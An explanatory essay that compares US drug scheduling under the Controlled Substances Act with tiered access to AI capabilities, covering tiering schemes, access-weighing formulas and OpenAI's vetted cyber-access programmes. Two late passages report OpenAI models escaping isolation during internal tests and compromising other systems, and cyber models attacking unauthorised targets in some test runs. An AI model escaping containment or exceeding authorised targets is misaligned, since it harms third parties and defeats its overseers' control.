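# Drug scheduling as a model for tiered access to AI capabilities

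## How US drug scheduling works, and why AI access is compared with it

Drug scheduling sorts drugs into legal classes, each with its own rules on who may make, supply and possess them. The United States does this under the Controlled Substances Act (CSA), which Congress passed in October 1970 to replace various older tax, trade and criminal laws. The Act has five classes, called schedules, ranging from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule V, the least strict. It exempts alcohol and tobacco by name, and it does not cover most medicines. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service legal overview for members of Congress, cites a government estimate that controlled drugs make up 10 to 11 per cent of US prescriptions.

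Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. Some AI systems can find flaws in software or design proteins, abilities that are valuable in a security team or a laboratory but dangerous elsewhere. One response is tiered access, which means giving users different AI capabilities according to the risk of the capability and what the provider knows about the user. Drug law is a large working example of such a system, and its results over more than fifty years have been poor. In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, the law professors Lawrence and Pozen (2026) blame the Act for mass imprisonment, for keeping drugs from people who need them and for enabling the opioid crisis, but they would keep its scheduling framework and repair it.

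### The five schedules

Officials must normally make three findings about a drug before placing it in a schedule. These cover its potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States, and its safety or the dependence it causes. The table condenses these findings from the Act's text in the United States Code, *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2023).

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Example |
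|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Oxycodone |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Alprazolam |
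| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Weak codeine mixtures |

Schedules I and II both require a finding that a drug has a high potential for abuse. The main difference is whether the drug has an accepted medical use, a phrase whose meaning lawyers and doctors have disputed for decades. Heroin and oxycodone are both opioids with a high potential for abuse, but American doctors prescribe oxycodone for pain and may not prescribe heroin for anything. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use, while Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. A schedule number is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a drug is, because it also reflects the drug's medical usefulness.

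The lower schedules have no fixed scale, so an official placing a drug in Schedule IV has to compare it with the drugs in Schedule III. Congress never defined "potential for abuse" in the Act. A drug's schedule can depend on its strength and what it is mixed with, as well as on the molecule. The original lists put certain mixtures with up to 1.8 grams of codeine per 100 millilitres in Schedule III, and mixtures with up to 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres, plus other medicinal ingredients, in Schedule V.

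Lawrence and Pozen point out that the five schedules amount to only three kinds of control. Schedule I is a ban with a narrow exception for research. Patients can get drugs in Schedules II to V through a doctor, under rules of varying strictness. Under the Act, everything else, such as caffeine, is an ordinary market good.

### How a drug gets its schedule

Congress wrote the first lists itself, and it can still add, move or remove a drug by passing a law, with no scientific finding at all. The Act also gives scheduling power to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal drug police, since that agency's creation in 1973. For each drug the DEA must consider eight factors:

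1. its actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence of its effects on the body;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now;
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. any risk to public health;
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor, meaning a chemical one step away from a drug already under control.

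Congress did not assign weights to the factors. In 1975 a court quoted an internal memorandum from the federal health department that described them as mostly "vague and redundant". Two of the factors concern abuse that has already happened, so officials have little evidence to use when a drug is new to the streets.

A scheduling proceeding can start with the DEA, a request from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or a petition from any interested party. The DEA's *The Controlled Substances Act* lists manufacturers, medical societies, state agencies and individual citizens among those who may petition. In a case that a federal appeals court decided in 2019, the plaintiffs documented an average delay of about nine years in deciding petitions to reclassify a drug.

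To proceed, the DEA must first ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that approves medicines, prepares the evaluation and recommends either a schedule or no control. Under the Act, these recommendations bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. According to The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026), HHS used this veto in 2018 to stop the DEA from scheduling kratom, a plant-based painkiller that some people take instead of opioids.

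Lawyers disagree about how long the health findings bind the DEA. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes between agencies, concluded in April 2024 that they bind it only until formal rulemaking begins. After that, the DEA owes them "significant deference" but may weigh other evidence. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025), the law professor Mason Marks argues that they bind throughout, because Congress split the power between two departments so that medical judgement would balance police judgement. The sentence that makes the findings binding has no end date, which favours Marks, but it appears in a subsection about what the Attorney General must do before proceedings start, which favours the Office. The veto is also a weak check when HHS does not evaluate a drug independently. Marks gives the example of MDMA (ecstasy). According to The Regulatory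 Review, HHS repeated the DEA's conclusions about MDMA without independent evidence or an expert panel, and research on the drug then stopped for twenty years.

The DEA then starts the rulemaking by publishing a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It takes public comments and offers a hearing before it makes a final rule. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a May 2026 proposal to place the dissociative drug diphenidine in Schedule I, gave the public until June 25 to comment. Opponents can challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court, which must accept the DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

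Rescheduling a drug can be slow even with a president's backing. President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's status in October 2022, and the proposal to move the drug to Schedule III appeared in May 2024. An administrative judge cancelled the hearing on the proposal in January 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the process as fast as the law allowed.

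In 1984, Congress allowed the DEA to put an unscheduled drug in Schedule I by order, after thirty days' notice, if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA need consider only the pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse and the risk to public health. HHS may comment but has no veto, and courts cannot review the order. The order lasts two years, with one more year available if proceedings for permanent control are under way. The DEA used this power in 2018 against a whole class of fentanyl-related substances. It cannot use the power to remove a drug from Schedule I. Since 2015, the DEA has also had 90 days to issue an interim rule for a new medicine once the FDA has approved it and HHS has recommended Schedule II, III, IV or V.

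### From quota to prescription: the case of oxycodone

A drug's schedule determines what people may do with it. The DEA describes the aim as a "closed system" of distribution, in which everyone who handles a controlled drug, apart from the patient, holds a DEA registration or a specific exemption. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, doctors and researchers who hold a registration are called registrants. The system exists to prevent diversion, which is the movement of a legally made drug to people with no right to it.

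The DEA limits how much oxycodone manufacturers can make. Each year it estimates how much of every Schedule I and II drug the country needs for medicine, research, industry, export and reserve stocks, and sets a national production quota for each. It divides the quota among the manufacturers that apply, after looking at each one's sales and stocks. If it cuts a firm's quota below what the firm has already made, it subtracts the excess from the next year's quota. For oxycodone and four other opioids, section 826 of the United States Code has since 2018 also required the DEA to estimate how much of each drug people divert, using evidence such as overdose deaths, and to reduce the quota to match. If the DEA raises the quota for one of these opioids from the previous year, it must explain why the benefit to public health clearly outweighs the risk. When a Schedule II drug is in shortage, a manufacturer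 can ask for a larger quota, and the DEA has thirty days to review the request.

The manufacturer also needs a registration, which it renews every year. For drugs in Schedules I and II, the DEA must find that the registration is consistent with the public interest. For Schedules III to V, the DEA must register the applicant unless it finds that the registration would be inconsistent with the public interest. The registration covers named drugs only, and under section 823 of the United States Code it does not entitle the holder to exceed its quota. The firm keeps its stock in a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. Under its regulations, the DEA intends to inspect every manufacturer of Schedule I and II drugs once a year.

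To buy oxycodone, a distributor must place a written order on a special form, which is required only for drugs in Schedules I and II. A copy goes to the DEA, and the record must be kept for two years. The distributor must also run a system for spotting suspicious orders from the pharmacies it supplies, such as orders of unusual size or frequency or orders that depart from a pharmacy's normal pattern. Courts have suggested other warning signs, including a pharmacy where many customers pay cash for controlled drugs. Registrants count their stocks every two years and record what comes in and goes out, and a DEA database tracks many of the transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

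A doctor makes the last decision. Doctors and pharmacies need registrations too, but the DEA must grant one to most state-licensed practitioners who apply, and Lawrence and Pozen call the process "almost ministerial". A prescription must have a legitimate medical purpose, but the Act otherwise mostly leaves the choice of patient to the doctor. The pharmacist may not refill the oxycodone prescription, so a patient who needs more must go back to the doctor for a new one. Patients don't need to register, but they commit a crime if they pass the tablets on, even for free.

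Patients have no lawful way to get heroin. Researchers can work with it in federally approved studies, but anyone else who makes, sells or possesses it commits a crime. Alprazolam, a sedative sold as Xanax, is among the less strictly controlled drugs. Its makers, distributors and pharmacies must register, and patients need a prescription. But the DEA sets no production quota for it, distributors can buy it without the special order form, and pharmacists may refill prescriptions within limits.

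### What AI access means

Every control in that chain applies to a physical substance that someone has to make by the gram and can lock in a cabinet. The core of an AI model, by contrast, is its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

Companies offer models to the public in two main ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can log, limit or end their use. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer can't log, limit or end use of the downloaded copy. *Structured access* (2022) set out the safety case for hosting, which is that users get the benefit of the tool without enough information to build a modified version, and the provider can later withdraw a capability that proves unsafe. The paper's analogy is a keycard that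 opens certain rooms of a building, not drug scheduling.

Developers also give their models safeguards, meaning training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. These safeguards are harder to apply when the same capability can be used for both protection and harm. A security engineer may ask a model to search a program for flaws in order to repair them, and a criminal may ask for the same search in order to break in. The work is the same until someone finds a flaw, and the requests may be worded the same way, so a filter that checks only the request has little basis for telling them apart. The provider can refuse both people, serve both, or learn something about who is asking.

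A pharmacist is in much the same position with oxycodone, since the same tablet can treat pain after surgery or feed an addiction. Congress opened the Controlled Substances Act by finding that many drugs are necessary to health and that their improper use does substantial harm. It then placed conditions on the people who handle the drugs, which is the main reason to compare AI access with drug scheduling.

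Anthropic, a US developer, divided access in a similar way in 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), it reserved its Claude Mythos 5 model for selected organisations and gave general customers Claude Fable 5, which had extra protections. When a query to Fable 5 went beyond what it was allowed to answer, the system passed the query to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or left it unanswered.

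### Who has made the comparison

Few people have compared AI access with drug law, and those who have did so loosely. The Daily Beast's *Why the Government Should Regulate AI Like We Do Drugs and Guns*, apparently from the winter of 2022–23, makes the comparison only in its headline. The article is about a White House list of AI principles, new rules in China and Europe, and the idea of a US Department of AI. A June 2026 newsletter called frontier AI (the most capable models) a controlled substance, but only as a label, without proposing a scheme.

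In a footnote, Lawrence and Pozen suggest that scheduling deserves study as a regulatory tool outside drug policy. As they describe it, scheduling is distinctive because the legislature sets the packages of rules in advance and an agency decides only which package applies to each item. They leave the idea to further work and don't name a field where it might be used. There appears to be no detailed proposal to copy the Controlled Substances Act for AI, with its findings, registrations and quotas.

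Some AI proposals, however, have similar tiers but derive them differently. *RTFB* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would sort AI systems into tiers by the security risks they might pose. Systems whose training took fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would start in the lowest tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: deliberately limited systems for learning, which people could use anonymously; stronger systems for research, with registration and identity checks; and frontier systems for vetted organisations. Its main principle is that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. That principle contains no reference to drug schedules and no separate test of usefulness, which is half of what the Act measures.

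AI proposals more often draw on models other than scheduling, and drug approval is the one most easily confused with it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the FDA, along with the regulators of aviation and nuclear power, as a model for licensing AI, and considers licences for training a model, releasing its weights and offering hosted access. But the FDA and the DEA do different jobs. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's statute as a consumer protection law that keeps unsafe or ineffective products off the market, and the CSA as a set of distribution controls against misuse. Oxycodone is subject to both. An "FDA for AI" would decide whether a model is fit for release, but would leave open most of the questions about who may then use it and for what.

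Other writers borrow from biosafety and nuclear safety rules. Biosafety levels grade laboratories by the danger of the microbes they handle, and Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 safety policy on them. Nuclear hazard categories grade facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. Both systems mainly set how carefully an institution must contain something dangerous, so they are more useful for protecting model weights from theft than for deciding which of millions of customers should get access.

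The US government has actually restricted access to AI through export controls, which limit what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. On June 12, 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, it applied such controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* recounts that the order blocked foreign nationals and that Anthropic complied by shutting off everyone, which seemed to be the only way to obey. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the emerging system "de facto licensing". By mid-July the models were available again, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Despite its delays, drug scheduling sets a higher standard for explaining decisions, because even in an emergency the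 DEA must publish its grounds thirty days before it acts.

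## Sorting capabilities into tiers

The CSA sorts substances, and chemists can usually agree on what a substance is. AI has no such obvious unit. A regulator could sort whole models, single capabilities, training data, or user requests. The choice matters because a strict class restricts everything in it. If officials sort whole models, one dangerous skill can restrict access to a model's harmless skills. Sorting requests lets officials leave the harmless ones unrestricted, but someone must then judge every request.

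### Models, users, data and requests

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US policy paper, proposes sorting whole models into hazard levels. Federal agencies for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would jointly set the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. The paper bases the levels on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, so a model's level would depend only on how dangerous it is.

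*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers developers three approaches to AI with cybersecurity skills. Under "Promote Access", developers spread lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible. Under "Manage Access", they control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give priority to certain defenders. Under "Deny by Default", they give the most dangerous capabilities to only a few selected defenders. Access depends on the user as well as the capability. Developers consider how securely a defender can handle the tool and how much society depends on that defender, so a telecoms company might get a capability that a small shop does not. Defenders benefit even under the strictest approach. In one example, a government keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to run mock attacks on other organisations' systems, so those organisations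 learn where they are weak.

A third possibility is to control what models learn. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about pathogens. Officials would judge data by what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from it. Level 0 holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 concerns traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics, and Level 3 traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

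Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. When the developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Its predictions improved after researchers trained it further on human viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data from experiments on what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence, and they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can also predict the most worrying traits this way, the levels will need revision.

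*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three sets, using 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists. The most dangerous set has 249 prompts, on topics such as evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and a model should refuse them. Specially vetted biosecurity experts could be an exception, using this set to test what a model still knows after its developer has added safeguards. Another 149 prompts cover research methods with notable potential for misuse, which a model should explain only to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless or borderline but safe, and a model should always answer them.

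### The max rule and a worked example

The most explicit sorting formula is in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, whose three tiers run from open learning tools to frontier systems for vetted organisations. An evaluator places a system on four axes:

- **Capability (C)** draws on the computing power used in training, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.
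- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.
- **Domain consequence (D)** is higher in fields such as biological design, defence and critical infrastructure.
- **Usage and safety (S)** combines the purpose for which the developer offers the system with the evidence that it behaves safely.

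Each axis points to Tier 1, 2 or 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Under this max rule, a low score on one axis cannot offset a high score on another. A developer cannot move a powerful system to a lower tier by describing it as a teaching aid because, as Toh and Jain write, "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". None of the axes measures a system's benefits.

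To illustrate what that omission means, suppose a developer has built a model that can find flaws in software, an ability that both defenders and criminals can use. The entries below are assumptions.

| Axis | Assumption about the model | Tier indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests show that it finds serious flaws which experts miss | 3 |
| Autonomy | It plans long searches, but people approve the main steps | 2 |
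| Domain consequence | Its users work on ordinary business software | 2 |
| Usage and safety | The developer offers it for security research | 2 |

The result is max(3, 2, 2, 2) = 3, so the model is in Tier 3. It would stay there even if hospitals then used it to repair thousands of flaws. A second model with the same scores and no defensive value would also be in Tier 3.

An official applying the CSA's test would put the first model in the counterpart of Schedule II and the second in the counterpart of Schedule I, because both have a high potential for misuse but only the first has an accepted use. Toh and Jain do not make this comparison themselves.

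The schemes are more alike in practice than in their labels. Vetted organisations can use Tier 3 systems if they accept identity checks and logging, which makes the tier closer to Schedule II than to Schedule I. Toh and Jain's ban is separate, and sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. The schemes therefore differ most over what to forbid. Officials can ban a drug because it has no accepted use, whereas Toh and Jain would ban a system because it is too powerful, however useful it might be.

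The CSA's accepted-use test has a serious drawback for new technology. The DEA has long held that a drug with even modest potential for abuse belongs in Schedule I if it has no accepted medical use, because all the other schedules require one. A new AI capability has no record of use, so an official who copied this test would start it in the strictest class. Under the max rule, the official could put a weak new system in Tier 1.

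### Weighing misuse against use

Both rules are cruder than an older proposal in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). The paper argues that almost any measure against bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which it calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It proposes judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the percentage of the legitimate value that it destroys. (One sentence in the paper inverts this second ratio, but the equation and examples use it as given here.) The product is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost, so a restriction does more good than damage when the product is above 1, leaving aside the cost of running it.

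In an invented example, the flaw-finding model's legitimate use is worth 100 units a year and its misuse does 40 units of harm, so its Value Ratio is 0.4. A total ban stops all of both, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.4, which means the ban does more harm than good. If vetting users instead stopped 80 per cent of the misuse and 10 per cent of the legitimate use, the Targetedness Ratio would be 8 and the product 3.2, because vetting would prevent 32 units of harm while losing 10 units of legitimate value.

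Under this calculation, the right degree of restriction depends partly on how well a provider can tell its users apart. A capability could move to a looser class because identity checks had improved, with no change in the model. Officials using the CSA's findings or the max rule have no direct way to take that into account. But nobody knows the calculation's inputs before a model's release, and estimates of misuse remain poor afterwards. An official can at least answer a yes-or-no question about accepted use, although the history of marijuana shows how much the answer depends on what "accepted" means.

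### What counted as accepted medical use

Congress did not define "accepted medical use", so the DEA supplied its own definitions. In 1972 a campaign group, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws, petitioned the government to take marijuana out of Schedule I. After years of refusals and lawsuits, the DEA's administrative law judge, Francis Young, held hearings. In 1988 he concluded that marijuana had an accepted medical use for some patients and recommended moving it to Schedule II.

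The head of the DEA rejected the recommendation in 1989. Under the test he applied, a drug's supporters had to show, among other things, that it was generally available and that a substantial share of doctors used it. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 1991 because it could not see how any Schedule I drug could meet those conditions when the law forbade doctors to prescribe it. In 1992 the DEA adopted a five-part test that required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, adequate and well-controlled studies of effectiveness, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. Marijuana failed the test, and the court upheld the result in 1994. The DEA used the same test to reject further petitions in 2016.

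In 2023 HHS instead asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of using marijuana as a medicine under state law, and whether credible science supported at least one use. More than 30,000 practitioners could recommend the drug to some six million registered patients, and HHS concluded that marijuana belonged in Schedule III. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed in 2024 that the five-part test was too narrow. In April 2026, 54 years after the petition, the government moved marijuana to Schedule III, but only in part.

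The change in 2023 came partly from scientific advances and partly from counting a different kind of evidence. AI regulators would also have to choose which evidence to count, and their definition of "accepted defensive use" would determine much of the sorting. Few models would qualify in their first years if the definition required controlled trials showing that a model makes networks safer. If it required only that many security professionals already used the model, a developer could create the evidence by releasing the model widely before anyone classified it.

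### The research trap

The five-part test required large clinical studies, and Schedule I made those studies difficult. A doctor with an ordinary DEA registration can do research on Schedule II drugs, but needs a separate registration for Schedule I work, and HHS must review the researcher's qualifications and study plan. From 1968 until 2021, marijuana researchers also had only one lawful American source of the plant, a farm at the University of Mississippi. These restrictions slowed the research that might have justified loosening them. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine listed marijuana's Schedule I status among the barriers to research on it, and in November 2022 Congress passed a law to speed up the approval of marijuana studies.

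In AI, auditors and safety researchers are most exposed to a similar trap. Anderljung and Hazell warned that cutting academics off from advanced models for fear of misuse could weaken society's ability to understand those models' limits. Toh and Jain would require access throughout Tiers 2 and 3 for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues would let researchers run their code on sensitive data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that have passed a check. Drug researchers have no equivalent because they need the substance itself.

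Giving researchers access carries different dangers in AI than in drug research. Heroin in a laboratory safe stays there unless a person removes it. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research exemption for AI therefore needs strong containment even when every researcher is honest.

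Proof of medical benefit can take a drug out of Schedule I, but under Toh and Jain's rules, proof of benefit would not change an AI system's tier or the access allowed within it. Evidence of safety widens access within a tier, and it can move a system down a tier if an evaluator had placed it one tier higher for lack of evidence. A useful but dangerous system would stay in Tier 3 until the evaluators redrew the tiers.

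### One substance in two schedules

Split scheduling partly remedies this rigidity by placing an approved medicine in a less restrictive schedule than its active ingredient. THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana, is in Schedule I. Marinol, a medicine for nausea, is synthetic THC dissolved in sesame oil inside a soft capsule. The DEA put it in Schedule II in 1986 and moved it to Schedule III in 1999, after finding little sign of abuse. In 2000, Congress placed GHB, a sedative that criminals have used to drug their victims, in Schedule I and approved medicines containing it in Schedule III, but anyone who deals illegally in the medicine faces Schedule I penalties.

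Split scheduling is the closest drug-law parallel to offering one model in two forms, as Anthropic did with the restricted Mythos 5 and the more heavily protected Fable 5. In both cases the regulator or provider classifies the finished product, so a safer form can reach more people. The parallel depends on how hard it is to undo the protection. Extracting THC from a capsule takes some effort and yields one dose at a time, while a user who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it with everyone. Toh and Jain would look for evidence that safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. A system that failed would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up a tier. The GHB rule suggests also treating anyone who strips the safeguards from a model as a user of the unprotected version.

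### Who should sort

The main complaint about the DEA is that a police agency defines a medical term, applies it and then enforces the result. The DEA overrode its own judge, Young, on MDMA as well as marijuana. He recommended Schedule III for MDMA in 1986, and the agency chose Schedule I. Marks reads the Act as making HHS's findings binding throughout, which would curb the DEA's power. Lawrence and Pozen's account suggests that Congress is also part of the problem, because its ready-made packages of rules would have forced even an agency that sorted drugs better to choose between a near-total ban and prescription use.

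AI developers do most of the sorting themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which set thresholds at which a capability would call for stronger protection. A company can revise such a policy quickly, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level to its framework in April 2026. A company can also leave its reasoning unexplained. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed Anthropic's policy, found no account of how the company had defined its thresholds, and quoted its admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

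A company selling access to AI has reasons to sort capabilities too loosely, whereas the DEA, as a drug police force, has reasons to sort drugs too strictly. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

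Toh and Jain consider letting developers assign their own tiers fast but unverified, and setting thresholds in law authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, that would certify each system's tier. The best-known candidate, Britain's AI Security Institute, has not offered to do this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute its expertise to shared standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from an inquiry by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to examine models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

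The history of drug scheduling supports separating the evaluator from the body that enforces the rules, but a separate evaluator adds little if it copies another agency's conclusions, as HHS did with MDMA. An AI evaluator would need its own access to the models, its own tests, and findings that the final decision-maker could not simply set aside. The White House's SI Force has taken a more modest step, giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire their own external safety auditors.

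## Deciding who gets access, and on what terms

Drug law splits the decision about who gets access between the DEA, which registers those who handle controlled drugs, and doctors, who choose the patients. In AI, the developer usually makes the whole decision. For example, OpenAI decides who can join Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests.

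### Drug controls and their AI counterparts

Developers do not cite drug law when they describe these programmes, so the comparison below is not theirs. Most of the AI entries come from Daybreak.

| Drug control | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | Identity checks on people and business checks on organisations | The seller decides, and need not approve a qualified applicant |
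| Prescription for a medical purpose | Approval for a stated purpose, such as testing one's own systems | The applicant describes the need, and no outside professional examines it |
| Safes and vaults | Hardware security keys and approved networks | These protect an account, because the user never holds the model |
| Sales records and suspicious-order reports | Logs and monitoring for misuse | The seller keeps the logs, while drug firms report to the DEA |
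| Production quotas | Usage limits on each account | Nobody estimates how much use the country needs |
| Loss of registration | Loss of access | The seller acts under its own terms, while the DEA must follow a statute |
| Independent doctor and pharmacist | None | The seller deals directly with the user |

Drug quotas have a particularly weak counterpart in AI access. A usage limit restricts one customer, but it does not cap the total supply of a dangerous capability. In April 2026, Anthropic even subsidised use of its restricted model by offering selected organisations up to $100 million in credits.

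The most important gap in the comparison with drug scheduling is that no one between OpenAI and a Daybreak customer has the role of a doctor or pharmacist. A doctor holds a state licence and owes a duty to the patient, and a pharmacist can refuse a prescription that looks wrong. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's partner programme. Ordinary customers may not resell their access, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the firms that may use the models in security products and client work. When a partner provides a managed service, OpenAI requires the partner's trained staff to operate the model while the client receives only the result. This is more like a hospital giving an injection than a pharmacy handing over tablets. But the partner earns money from the work, and OpenAI chooses the partners.

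### OpenAI's levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access for cybersecurity. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

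Anyone who stole a defender's account would get the defender's access. From June 1, OpenAI therefore required individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused and offered defensive help, while the version for verified defenders built the demonstration. The second was to try the attack on a named live system. The version for verified defenders refused, and GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tools to do it. The request contained no proof that the system's owner had agreed, so OpenAI had to rely on what it already knew about the customer, much as a pharmacist relies on a prescription rather than on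 what the patient says.

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models with special training in security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as getting around login checks:

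| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue approval changes almost nothing. The decision that matters is who gets into Red.

An organisation first fills in a form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately checks whether the applicant is suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, approval for Blue does not carry over to Red, and an administrator must still turn on access for specific users or projects. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more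 widely, and warns that buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, each of which needed separate approval to use it. By default, requests sent directly from customers' software must come from approved networks. OpenAI's own tests show why it was cautious. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers.

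OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. It had given the same rating to GPT-6 Astra, a general model that ordinary customers can use with standard safeguards. The security lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks. A drug's schedule largely fixes the rules on access, but OpenAI applied very different rules to these two models despite their shared rating. The arrangement resembles split scheduling, because the product's safeguards determine who can have it.

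Vetting customers does not remove every danger, because an AI model, unlike a drug, can choose a target its user has not authorised. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test that surrounded a hard task with services that were easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions.

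### How other programmes choose users

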